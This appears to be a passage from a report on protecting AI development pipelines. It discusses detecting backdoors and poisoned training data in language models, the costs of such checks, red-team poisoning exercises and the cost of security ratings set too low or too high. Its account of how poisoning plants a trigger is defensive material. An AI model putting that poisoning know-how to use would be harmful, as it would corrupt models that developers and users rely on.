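Banerjee suggests running the whole training dataset through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, provided the developer can prove that nobody has altered the stored dataset since training. The poisoned documents contain the trigger, so this could reveal the backdoor and the trigger together. Processing text takes about a third of the computing power needed to train on it. For a $200 million training run, the check would therefore cost at least $67 million, and more if the model has to write long answers.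 It could also miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the data.

Some mistaken ratings are harder to discover than others. A developer that underrates availability finds out at the first long outage, or earlier if a recovery drill takes three days instead of the planned three hours. A mistake about integrity may go unnoticed for months and then appear as strange behaviour that nobody can trace. The developer may never discover that it underrated confidentiality, so a year without a known theft is weak evidence that a low rating was right.

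Deliberate tests give better evidence. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise exercises in which intelligence specialists attack developers' infrastructure and private companies try to poison the developers' models. A developer can run smaller versions itself, for example by asking a trusted employee to slip marked examples into post-training data. If the examples reach a trial run without anyone noticing, post-training needs more protection, whatever its rating.

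Overrating a stage's need for protection also does damage, but it usually shows up in delayed work rather than incident reports. If researchers wait a week for approvals and reviewers never reject or question a request, the approval rule may be slowing work more than its protection justifies. Before relaxing the rule, the developer should submit a request that reviewers ought to refuse, to check whether they are approving everything without reading it.
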